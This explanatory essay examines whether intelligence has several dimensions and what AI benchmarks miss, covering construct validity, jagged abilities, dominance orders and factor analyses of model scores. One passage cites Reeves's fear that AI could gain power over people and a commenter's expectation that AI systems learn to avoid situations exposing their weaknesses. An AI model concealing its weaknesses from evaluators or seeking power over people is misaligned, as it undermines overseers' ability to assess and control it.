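# Multidimensional intelligence and what capability tests may miss

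## The argument and the terms it uses

Some researchers and philosophers hold that intelligence has several dimensions, and they suspect that the tests companies and governments use to find out what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do cover only some of them. A dimension here is an ability on which systems can differ at least somewhat independently of their other abilities. Written exams for people have a similar gap. They test long division, which a person does in steps that each depend on the one before, but not finding a friend's face in a crowd, which a person does at a glance, usually without being able to say how.

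In four lines, the argument is this:

1. Nobody can put intelligence on one scale without making arbitrary choices.
2. Some able systems solve problems in parallel, working on many parts at once, or by other methods unlike human deliberation.
3. People build capability tests around human tasks, human working times and written steps.
4. So the scores can miss abilities, or rank systems wrongly.

Each line of argument calls for a different kind of evidence. The claim about a single scale is partly a matter of statistics. Suppose system A gets 90 out of 100 on a mathematics test and 40 on a test of counting objects in pictures, while system B gets 60 and 80. If mathematics carries three quarters of the weight, A wins by 77.5 to 65. With equal weights, B wins by 70 to 65. Someone has to choose the weights, and it is hard to see what would make one choice correct. The choice would matter less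 if scores on different tests mostly rose and fell together, since almost any weighting would then give the same order. The claim that some systems work by unfamiliar methods is about mechanisms, which experiments on animals and on AI models can address. The claim about test design may be true of one test and false of another.

The weighting problem can change which of two systems ranks higher even if both think exactly as people do, and a test can miss an ordinary human ability because nobody wrote a question for it. The claim about parallel and non-human methods raises the further possibility that test designers never think to look for some abilities, because no person has them or because they leave no written working.

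The conclusion is modest, since a single test that missed a single real ability would make it true. Anyone who relies on test scores will also want to know how often tests miss real abilities and how large the errors are, but the four lines alone don't establish either.

### How a language model produces an answer

Most of the present dispute concerns language models, which developers train on large amounts of text and people use to write, translate, summarise and answer questions. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model is a neural network, a very large set of simple connected units arranged in layers, and training adjusts the strength of the connections. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science to which over 100 experts contributed, describes how each layer turns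 the data into something more abstract. In a network for images, the first layers might detect edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into patterns such as faces.

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. In a language model, a forward pass produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. An answer of 200 tokens therefore takes about 200 forward passes.

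A chain of thought is intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so it can build on its earlier text. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A model that answered immediately proposed a sugar cube and justified it, while one that first wrote a chain of thought worked through the riddle line by line, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean. One riddle is weak evidence, but the technique has brought large gains in mathematics, programming and science. It can fail when a model fills its chain of thought with irrelevant or repetitive text.

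Long division on paper resembles a chain of thought. Finding the face is closer to a single forward pass, in which the network processes its input tokens in parallel and leaves no written record. The comparison is loose because a forward pass also works in steps, going through the network's layers in order.

### Evaluations, benchmarks and construct validity

A capability evaluation is a test meant to show what an AI system can do, as opposed to what it tends to do. A model that could write a convincing scam e-mail but almost always declines has the capability without the tendency. One form of evaluation is red-teaming, in which people search a system for weaknesses and ways to misuse it. Another is the uplift study, in which researchers compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Many evaluations rely on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring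 rule, that testers give to many systems to compare them.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it and a metric that scores the task. Its example is GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is exact match. An invented item in the same style might be "A baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 61 rolls. How many are left?" A scoring program gives the model a point only if the final number in its reply matches the answer key, which is 35. An answer of 34 gets nothing, however sensible the working. The model's score is the share of items it gets right.

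This kind of scoring does not depend on method. A model that multiplies and then subtracts gets the same point as a model that reproduces the answer to a nearly identical problem from its training data. So if such benchmarks favour step-by-step work, it is because they use problems that people normally solve in steps, not because of the scoring.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. A high score on GSM8K could be good evidence of multi-step mathematical reasoning in general, or only of success on the test's own problems. To find out, researchers can check whether the items cover all the important parts of the ability, whether scores predict how a system performs later and in other settings, and whether scores correlate strongly with scores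 on other tests of the same ability but less with scores on tests of different abilities.

Many benchmarks lack such checks. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Exact matching was used for at least part of the scoring in 81.3% of the articles, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Even so, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities.

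The review gives mixed support to the claim that people build tests around the human case. Human exams and other existing sources supplied items for 38.2% of the benchmarks, and 32.4% of the articles included a comparison with human performance. New handwritten items appeared in 43.3% of the benchmarks and items generated by language models in 31.2%, with some overlap. A handwritten item may still be a human task in every sense that matters to the argument, so 38.2% is probably too low an estimate of how many benchmarks depend on the human case. The review covers only published work on text and images, which leaves out tests that companies run in private.

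### Errors in both directions

AI systems may sometimes be cleverer than their scores suggest, though this is not what the argument claims. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed required answers in a structured format, such as JSON, and the format itself can be hard for models to produce. A model that solves the problem but misplaces a bracket loses the point, even though the bracket has nothing to do with the ability being tested. Psychologists would call this a failure of performance rather than competence.

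But a human exam can also make a machine look more capable than it is. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses this problem in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of her keynote at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. She argues that exams such as the SAT or medical licensing tests rely on assumptions that hold for people but not for AI systems. An examiner can normally assume that a candidate has not memorised a vast number of similar questions. A language model's training data, however, may have included the exact questions, which researchers call data contamination. Even if it didn't, the model may piece together an answer from similar questions. It may also use a shortcut, a method that gives right answers on the test questions but fails on variations of them.

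A test can overstate a model's ability even when none of its questions have leaked. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that contestants sit without calculators. The problem writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, which helps human contestants and does little harm to the exam as a test of mathematical talent. Language models, however, struggle with arithmetic on larger numbers, so a good AIME score would not predict how they do there. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues report that models' accuracy on mathematics problems can fall significantly when someone adds irrelevant information to the question.

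Errors of both kinds can occur in the same system and even on the same test, and they may not cancel out. Someone who accepts the argument should therefore be less certain about what a score means, and has no general reason to adjust scores upwards.

### Why the question matters in practice

Companies use capability evaluations to decide whether and how to release a model. Bengio and colleagues recount that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that year. These frameworks typically commit a company to specific protective measures once its systems reach a set level of capability. If the tests miss an ability, a system can pass that level without anyone noticing. Overestimating an ability also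 does harm. In some simulated settings, AI systems have diagnosed patients more accurately than physicians but lacked the reliability and consistency that clinical work requires, so a hospital that relied on the test results alone could put patients at risk.

Regulators depend on the same evidence. A few jurisdictions have begun to turn companies' voluntary risk management practices into legal requirements. Policymakers have no widely accepted taxonomy of AI capabilities, so they have to infer what systems can do from many separate benchmarks. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap", in which systems that do impressively in tests do worse in real use. They call the systems' abilities "jagged" because models that solve competition mathematics at gold-medal level may fail to count the objects in an image. They conclude that a single metric can hardly capture such uneven abilities.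 This is close to the first line of the argument, but they base it on test results rather than a theory of intelligence.

Forecasts rest on test scores too. One widely used measure is the length of software task that AI systems can complete 80% of the time, where length means how long the task takes a human professional. *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that this length had doubled roughly every seven months over six years, and that if the trend continues, AI systems could complete tasks of several days by 2030. Because the unit is human working time, the measure misses any ability, however important, that does not help systems complete tasks that take people longer. The measure may also overstate progress, because its tasks leave out much of what makes real projects messy, such as incomplete information.

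### Who presses the argument and who resists it

Few people defend all four lines together. The technology writer Kevin Kelly attacked the idea of a single scale in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), and the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel developed the objection in more detail in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, questions whether even humans are truly general and argues that the field should stop using human-like generality as its goal. Mitchell concentrates on test design, and most of her examples concern scores that are too high.

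On the other side, *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, accepts that intelligence may have many dimensions but argues that one system could still be better than another on all of them. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has objected to LeCun's view that human intelligence only seems general. In an exchange that The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that brains and the large models behind current AI can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

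Both replies address the claims about scale and generality, and they are somewhat persuasive against them. They mostly don't affect the claim about test design, which concerns what a particular benchmark shows about a system as it is now rather than what the system could learn with unlimited time and memory.

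## What it means for intelligence to have several dimensions

Kelly argues against a single scale of intelligence on his blog, The Technium. If intelligence had only one dimension, he says, people should be able to rank animals as different as a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla from least to most intelligent, but nobody has evidence for such a ranking. He says a squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, although its mind is weaker in other ways. Calculators and search engines also beat people at arithmetic and recall. Kelly therefore thinks of intelligence as many types of thinking, each with its own scale, and concludes that calling anything "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

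Kelly also compares the single scale of intelligence to the old idea of a ladder of evolution with humans at the top. Every living species has some three billion years of unbroken reproduction behind it, so bacteria are as highly evolved as people. But this analogy isn't evidence about intelligence, since two species can have evolved for equally long and still differ enormously in how well they solve problems. A sympathetic reading of Kelly in the magazine The New Atlantis has the same problem. It dismisses the question of whether a dog, a crow or a chimp is more intelligent because all three are equally well adapted to their niches. A fern is equally well adapted to its niche too, yet it can't solve the problems those animals can.

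Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a more careful case against what they call the linear model, which places all intelligent beings, at least roughly, on one line from less to more intelligent. Narrow AI, such as a chess program, comes low on the line because it does only a few things, however well. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI about as capable as a person at most mental tasks, comes next. Superintelligence is further up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all domains of interest.

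Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that the human level is a poor marker on this line. It shifts over time. People regarded mastery of chess as a pinnacle of intellect until machines achieved it. It is also vague, since nobody knows how much strength in one area should make up for weakness in another. The choice of humans is itself hard to justify, because apes presumably have general intelligence too, and people are bad at many things, including holding much in working memory and reasoning about abstract propositions.

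Their deeper objection is the weighting problem, which they extend to the list of tasks. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments through the use of information, and they call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. But there is no definitive list of these, so two testers could choose different, about equally plausible types of task and get very different scores for the same system. For example, working out the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room takes very complex visual processing, but it isn't obvious that this belongs on the same scale as verbal puzzles. Testers would have to choose a weight for vision or leave out a large part of human cognition.

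Chilson and Schwitzgebel get some support from the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued in 1983 that people have several intelligences, such as linguistic, musical and spatial intelligence, rather than one all-purpose ability. Schnapp notes that critics of such theories prefer narrower, measurable definitions of intelligence that would exclude many of these skills. People who do well on one kind of mental test also tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise as a general factor. This is hard to reconcile with a theory of largely separate intelligences. Chilson and Schwitzgebel nevertheless cite Gardner for the view that human intellectual skills correlate poorly, which is probably the weakest part of their case. They could drop it without much loss, because they also argue that even if IQ tests track broader abilities in people, that is a fact about one species and need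 not hold for a language model.

### Strange, savant and jagged systems

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the typical human pattern of abilities "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to have "strange intelligence". The terms describe how similar a system is to people, not how capable it is. A system is outwardly familiar if it acts as people do, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms. A chatbot could therefore pass for a person in conversation and still be inwardly strange.

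Strange systems are hard to test because people expect abilities to come in the usual combinations. A person who can explain tax law can almost certainly count the chairs in a room, so an examiner wouldn't bother to check, but an examiner testing an AI system has to check both. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a high score on an IQ test does not show that a model has the other abilities a high-scoring person would have, and that a bizarre mistake does not show that it lacks them. For example, researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image classifier mislabels it. Optical illusions fool people too, and nobody concludes from them that people lack general intelligence, though critics often take the classifier's mistakes as proof that it never understood what it was looking at.

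The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel extend, uses the term "savant systems" for AI that far exceeds people in some areas and falls well below them in others. She includes chatbots such as ChatGPT, which are much more general than a chess program but have struggled with tasks as basic as counting. To match a normal person's abilities, such a chatbot would have to get worse at some things as well as better at others, and developers have little reason to do that. A very powerful system could therefore arrive without a human-like stage before it, which could surprise people who expect that stage as a warning.

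The more common word for an uneven profile is "jagged", which Bengio and colleagues use. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence*, the term spread through a study involving consultants at the firm BCG and a blog post by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school. Mollick later suggested "Jagged AGI" for models that are superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but unreliable enough that it often takes a human expert to tell where they can be trusted (quoted in Willison, 2025). Bengio and colleagues reported that models have trouble with irrelevant details, and The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives an example. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The total is 190, whatever the size of the kiwis. All the models that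 researchers at Apple tested did substantially worse when problems included such details.

How jagged a system's abilities look depends on how we measure the difficulty of tasks. *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence* describes AI as jagged across tasks that people consider equally difficult, which more or less guarantees that people's own abilities will look smooth. If we instead measured difficulty by how hard tasks are for a language model, the model's abilities would look smooth and people's would look jagged.

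### Partial orders and dominance

A small example shows how much of Kelly's conclusion follows just from intelligence having several dimensions. Suppose testers score three systems out of ten on two abilities, then combine the scores twice, first with equal weights and then with weights of 0.3 and 0.7.

| System | First ability | Second ability | Equal weights | Weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
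| X | 9 | 3 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Y | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| Z | 10 | 8 | 9.0 | 8.6 |

As in the earlier example of mathematics and counting, whether X or Y ranks higher depends on the weights. They tie when the first ability gets 4/9 of the weight. Z ranks above both under any positive weights because it scores higher than either of them on both abilities. It leads X by 1 point on the first ability and 5 on the second, and it leads Y by 6 points on the first and 1 on the second.

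One system dominates another if it scores at least as high on every ability and higher on at least one. Z dominates X and Y, but neither X nor Y dominates the other. Dominance produces a partial order, a consistent ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. Consistent here means that if A dominates B and B dominates C, then A dominates C. Height gives a total order, because any two people are either equally tall or one is taller.

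Dominance doesn't require a common unit for the two abilities, which matters because nobody knows how many points of vision are worth a point of verbal reasoning. If the testers rescored the second ability out of 100, X would have 30 and Y would have 70. Y would now beat X under equal weights, by 37 to 19.5, but Z would still dominate both.

However, dominance becomes rarer as the list of abilities grows. If the testers add a third ability on which X scores 6 and Z scores 5, Z no longer dominates X. Adding abilities can never make X dominate Y or Y dominate X, because each keeps the lead it already has. If the abilities were independent and two systems were equally likely to lead on each, one would dominate in half of cases with two abilities, but in only one case in 512 with ten. Dominance would be much more common if the abilities were strongly correlated, or if one system were far more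 advanced than the other.

### Whether anything can be smarter than people

Kelly's inference fails if a person is X and a machine is Z, because intelligence has two dimensions in the example and Z is still smarter than X by any measure that gives credit for both. The Princeton CITP reply makes this point with baseball. Playing centre field takes running, throwing, accurate hitting and powerful hitting, among other skills, but every major-league centre fielder is far better than the post's author at all of them. A commenter objected that the skills of a centre fielder are well known and easy to measure, unlike those of intelligence. This difference is a good reason to doubt anyone who claims to have shown that a machine dominates people, but it doesn't make the claim meaningless.

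*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), a parody by Garfinkel and colleagues, attacked the same inference a few weeks before Kelly's essay appeared. It offers seven arguments that no machine could ever be larger than a human. One is that "human-level largeness" is undefined, since it could refer to height, weight, volume or any of infinitely many other measures. Any future machine, the argument goes, will surely be larger than people on some measures and smaller on others. But a container ship exceeds a person in height, weight and volume, so having many measures doesn't by itself prevent one thing from being larger than another. The common measures of size mostly rise together, however, and the parody doesn't show whether abilities do the same.

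Kelly's conclusion would still follow from a separate premise of his, that no single entity will do everything people do better than they do. He thinks this because engineers can't optimise every dimension at once. He points out that industrial machines as a class beat people at running, lifting and precision cutting, but no one machine beats an average person at everything.

Kelly's premise is plausible for systems built with the same resources. If every system had 12 points to divide between two abilities, none could dominate another. But Z has 18 points in total and X has only 12, and an AI developer can use far more computing power and data than any person has. The premise also depends on what counts as one entity. A program that passes arithmetic to a calculator and chess to a chess engine has the strengths of both, and Kelly himself expects people to combine different modes of thinking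 into larger "societies of mind". Whether trade-offs will prevent dominance is therefore an empirical question about future machines that can't be settled by counting dimensions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the more cautious claim that people will likely stay ahead at some things for as long as their architecture differs from that of AI.

In *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, an essay in his newsletter AGI Friday, Daniel Reeves grants that intelligence has many facets. He proposes saying that AGI has arrived when people can no longer find any way in which AI is less capable than they are. The date might be hard to name, just as it is hard to name the day a growing child becomes smarter than a chimp. He admits, though, that even an adult isn't smarter than a chimp in literally every way.

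This admission weakens his definition of AGI, which is close to dominance. If people don't dominate chimps, a machine shouldn't have to dominate people to count as smarter. Reeves's argument about risk still holds, however. Humans can irrigate deserts and eradicate diseases, and chimps continue to exist because humans let them, despite whatever chimps do better. He fears that AI could gain the same kind of power over people, and it could do so while still having some weaknesses. A commenter on the essay expects AI systems to keep doing some things that look incredibly dumb, but also to learn to avoid situations that expose their weaknesses, as people turn on the light before they enter a dark room.

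Reeves has in effect chosen a purpose, the ability to reshape the world, which makes some abilities matter more than others. This is compatible with Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view that general intelligence is always relative to the goals and environments of interest. People also don't always need exact weights to make a comparison. If everyone agreed that the first ability deserved at least half the weight, X would beat Y under every weighting consistent with that. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make this sort of comparison when they say that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible metric.

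Kelly is still right that two systems may have no overall ranking. This is probably true of people and current AI systems, since each is better at some things. The Princeton author thinks this could last for quite a while as machines pass people on one dimension after another. There would then be no single moment when machines overtook people, and anyone who named one would have chosen how much weight to give each dimension, perhaps without noticing.

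### Realists and pluralists

Some researchers doubt an assumption behind everything so far, that two systems can have more or less of the same ability. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) places AI researchers on a spectrum between two views. Realists believe that one universal process underlies intelligence in every system, that science can discover this process, and that people can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists believe that intelligence consists of many different processes, each of which makes sense only in the setting where it developed. Strict pluralists consider it impossible or meaningless to compare the intelligence of different systems.

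A desert ant in featureless terrain keeps track of how far and in which directions it has walked, and uses this to find its way home. A realist would say that ants and people both plan paths, and that their solutions differ in quality and detail. A pluralist would answer that "path planning" is a human description of two creatures that face different problems. The argument from dominance depends on something closer to the realist's answer, but it doesn't depend on a universal process. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that some approaches allow an AI to be radically non-human and still compare it with people on dimensions such as planning and reasoning. For many practical purposes, it is enough to know whether an animal or robot finds its way home.

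Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of strict pluralism. If every strategy that helps a species survive counts as intelligence, nearly every living thing is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that pluralists ask instead about other properties, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents. Reeves takes a similar approach.

The two camps also draw different conclusions from the same results. Performance on many kinds of task improves smoothly as developers build larger models and train them on more data. Realists take this as a sign of progress towards one general ability. As an example from this end of the spectrum, Oldenburg and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Bubeck and colleagues that described the language model GPT-4 as an early and incomplete AGI. Pluralists see models getting better at reproducing statistical patterns and developers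 getting better at their own benchmarks. Mitchell, their example of a pluralist, quotes the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared such claims of progress to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a Moon landing. In a talk summarised in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), Mitchell also rejected the idea of a "pure" intelligence separate from an agent's goals and limitations, since human learning depends on motives such as curiosity.

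Realists and pluralists also disagree about sudden jumps in ability. Realists may see a new ability appear when a model reaches a certain size, while pluralists suspect that the jump comes from how the test is scored. Suppose a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and earns a point only if the whole answer is right. Its expected score is then *p* to the tenth power. As *p* rises from 0.6 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score rises from under 1% to 11% to 60%. Steady improvement on individual digits can therefore look like a sudden gain in arithmetic ability.

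When a model fails at long-term planning, realists tend to see a missing component that engineers can add or more training can supply, while pluralists tend to see a basic mismatch between statistical pattern matching and human thought. The two groups also differ on policy. Realists worry most about a superintelligence and tend to favour rules for any system above a certain level of capability. Pluralists give more weight to harms in particular settings, such as biased decisions in criminal justice, and prefer separate rules for each use.

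Oldenburg and colleagues don't claim that every researcher fits one camp. Someone may believe in a universal process and still test each ability separately because no good universal test exists yet. Oldenburg and colleagues also describe realism in a way that allows that different systems might be best under different limits on time or memory, so a realist need not accept a single ranking from least to most intelligent.

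They argue that many of these disputes are philosophical and that more data won't settle them. This seems too pessimistic about some of the disputes. If failures at planning come from missing training, more training should remove them, and the improvement should carry over to kinds of planning problems the developers never used. If developers have only optimised for a benchmark, scores should rise much more on that benchmark than elsewhere. Researchers can check both predictions without first deciding what intelligence is.

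## What test scores show about the number of dimensions

The more closely scores on different tests rise and fall together, the less the choice of weights matters. Researchers can check how closely scores move together using a table with a row for each test-taker and a column for each test. Psychologists have analysed such tables for human test-takers for more than a century. AI researchers now do the same, with models in the rows and benchmarks in the columns.

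### From a table of scores to factors

The analysis starts from correlations. A correlation of 1 between two tests means that their scores rise together in a perfectly straight line, 0 means that they have no linear relationship, and −1 means that one falls as the other rises. Factor analysis tries to explain all the correlations in a table with a few unobserved variables, called factors. Analysts first rescale every test to the same average and spread. In the simplest version, with one factor, each score is then

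score = loading × factor + remainder

A test's loading is how strongly it reflects the factor. The remainder is everything specific to that test, including luck. If the remainders are unrelated to each other, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings.

Suppose the loadings are 0.9 for vocabulary, 0.8 for arithmetic, 0.7 for puzzles and 0.6 for memory. Vocabulary and arithmetic should correlate at 0.72, and puzzles and memory at 0.42. Analysts work backwards, from the correlations to the loadings. Four tests have six correlations but only four loadings, so the model may not fit all the correlations. If puzzles and memory correlated at 0.7 instead of 0.42, they would share something that the other tests lack, and a second factor could account for it. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance (the spread in its scores) that the factor accounts for.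 The four squares average 0.575, so this factor accounts for 57.5% of the total variance.

Many AI studies use a simpler related method, principal component analysis. It finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variance as possible, then repeatedly finds the next best sum that is uncorrelated with the earlier ones. It doesn't separate the variance that tests share from the variance specific to each test. A component's eigenvalue is the amount of variance it captures, measured in units of one test's variance. If a table has 12 tests and the first component has an eigenvalue of 9.53, that component accounts for 9.53/12, or 79%, of the total variance.

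Even a table of random numbers produces components, so analysts need a rule for which ones to keep. Under the Kaiser rule, they keep every component with an eigenvalue above 1, since it accounts for more variance than a single test. Parallel analysis also allows for chance. Analysts generate many random tables the same size as the real one and keep a component only if its eigenvalue exceeds 95% of the corresponding eigenvalues from the random tables. The choice of rule can change the result considerably. For the table of AI scores analysed in *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), both of these rules give one factor, but four factors score best on a common measure of statistical fit.

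### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that scores on very different mental tests all correlated positively. He proposed that a single variable, *g*, explained this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component of a set of human tests typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance. General factors extracted from independently built sets of tests correlate with each other above 0.95. The general factor also predicts education, job performance and health.

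That leaves around half of the variance for everything else. The psychologist John Carroll surveyed earlier factor analyses and described a hierarchy with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as accumulated knowledge and reasoning about new problems in the middle, and narrow abilities at the bottom. So human intelligence seems to have both a general factor and several dimensions.

Psychologists disagree about what *g* is. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy, and others have identified it with processing speed or a particular network in the brain. On these views, one underlying cause makes people better or worse at all mental tasks.

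Godfrey Thomson proposed a rival explanation in 1916, that different tests draw on overlapping sets of processes. If the mind had 100 small, independent processes and each test used 60 of them, picked at random, two tests would share about 36, and their scores would correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. Every pair of tests would correlate strongly, even though nothing in the mind corresponded to general intelligence.

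A third explanation is that gains in one ability lead to gains in others. A child who reads well picks up more words, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. Abilities that started out separate would become correlated over the years.

All three explanations predict positive correlations, so we can't tell from a general factor alone which is right. Krakauer distinguishes "psychometric *g*", the statistical pattern, from "psychological *g*", a real capacity that causes it. The evidence for the pattern is very strong, but someone can accept the pattern and still doubt that the capacity exists.

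### The general factor in AI models

The early AI studies found different numbers of factors. As Zhu recounts, in 2023 Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests, found an average correlation of 0.73 and extracted a general factor. They preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence, because it resembled accumulated knowledge more than the ability to reason about new problems.

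Newer studies mostly find one dominant factor. In his master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns used a public leaderboard's results on 19 kinds of puzzle, such as keeping track of shuffled objects and detecting sarcasm. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, used scores that the company Artificial Analysis publishes for well-known models. Zhu used a later snapshot from the same company of 421 configurations, each a model at one effort setting. Zhu's main results rest on the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Krakauer collected scores mainly from developers' own reports.

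| Analysis | Models or configurations | Tests | Share of the first factor or component | Factors kept by parallel analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of common variance | 5 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% of total variance | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% of total variance | 1 |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% of total variance | 1 |

The percentages aren't fully comparable, because common variance is only the variance that the extracted factors explain together. An analyst who extracts a single factor will always find that it explains 100% of the common variance. The results from Zhu and from Haznitrama and colleagues also aren't independent, since they come from the same company and share several benchmarks. Kearns probably found more factors partly because he had thousands of models. Chance correlations are close to zero in a table that large, so factors can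 pass even when they are much weaker.

The choice of tests also matters. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured only about half of the variance. The analysis covered a wider range of tasks, including video, computer use and games, which may be why the share was lower. It also estimated missing scores from those of similar models, so the figure is somewhat uncertain.

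### What the general factor may stand for

Height correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren because older children are taller and know more words. Similarly, later AI models are better at almost everything, so abilities with nothing else in common would still correlate in data covering several years of releases. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in models' scores on the general factor. In Kearns's data, model size, measured by number of parameters, accounts for a similar share.

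Researchers can subtract the part of each score that date or size predicts, then analyse what is left. The general factor usually shrinks but remains. When Kearns controlled for size, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. When Krakauer removed the time trend, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations stayed positive. Zhu's adjustment for date reduced the first factor from 74.5% to 59.6% of common variance, but the 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points, so there may have been no drop. Zhu points out that the adjustment also removes real progress, because later models benefit from better data and training methods.

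Kearns goes further and concludes that the dominant factor is an illusion that merely reflects size. His preferred statistical model includes size and has three main factors, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance, instead of one dominant factor. However, he also transformed the scores in a way that stretches out differences near the top and bottom of each test. The transformed scores gave almost the same three factors when he left size out, so the transformation seems to explain the change better than size does. A similar transformation had the opposite effect on Zhu's data, raising the first factor's share to 91.8%. How general AI models appear therefore depends on how the analyst expresses the scores.

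An Epoch AI article describes two possible worlds that would both produce a general factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, but the scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers work on them all. The history of AI includes examples that resemble each world. AlphaGo seems to fit the contingent world, since it was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Early language models look more like the deep world because they learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

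This distinction matters for what tests may miss. In the deep world, a high general score is decent evidence that a model will also be good at something nobody has tested. In the contingent world, it is almost no evidence about an ability that no benchmark covers and no customer requests, because developers have little reason to improve that ability.

Epoch AI finds a bit of evidence for the contingent world in the second component. Models that score high on it are relatively good at office and computer tasks, and relatively bad at very hard mathematics and understanding video. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest all came from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on models that write software and carry out tasks, and this didn't also make them exceptional at advanced mathematics. However, the component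 is only borderline significant, and the five versions of Claude aren't independent evidence.

Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is better evidence for the contingent world, since they would need it less if one ability determined performance on every task. Even so, training on it might improve performance well beyond the tasks it covers. The author suggests testing models on unusual tasks they haven't seen in training, then checking whether the results correlate with the general component. But outsiders don't know what models saw in training, so they can't easily tell which tasks would be unusual for them.

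### What a single score leaves out

A single number can lose information even when parallel analysis keeps only one factor. Zhu tested this with four benchmarks that imitate paid work or multi-step tool use, including one on banking tasks. For each of the four, Zhu predicted the scores of models left out of the fitting from their scores on the other eleven benchmarks, using either the plain average or three factors.

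The plain average explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores and the three factors explained 81%, which reduces the unexplained variance by about a sixth. The three factors also predicted seven of the eight other benchmarks better. This advantage is statistically clear with the linear methods that predicted best, but it reverses with methods based on decision trees. A single score therefore seems to capture most of the differences between these models but miss a small amount of useful information.

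Zhu had expected the four work benchmarks to form their own factor, but they didn't under the rule fixed in advance. The second component had an eigenvalue of 0.91, and parallel analysis with 96 configurations required 1.57. This is compatible with the better predictions, because a pattern can be too small to pass that threshold and still help predict scores.

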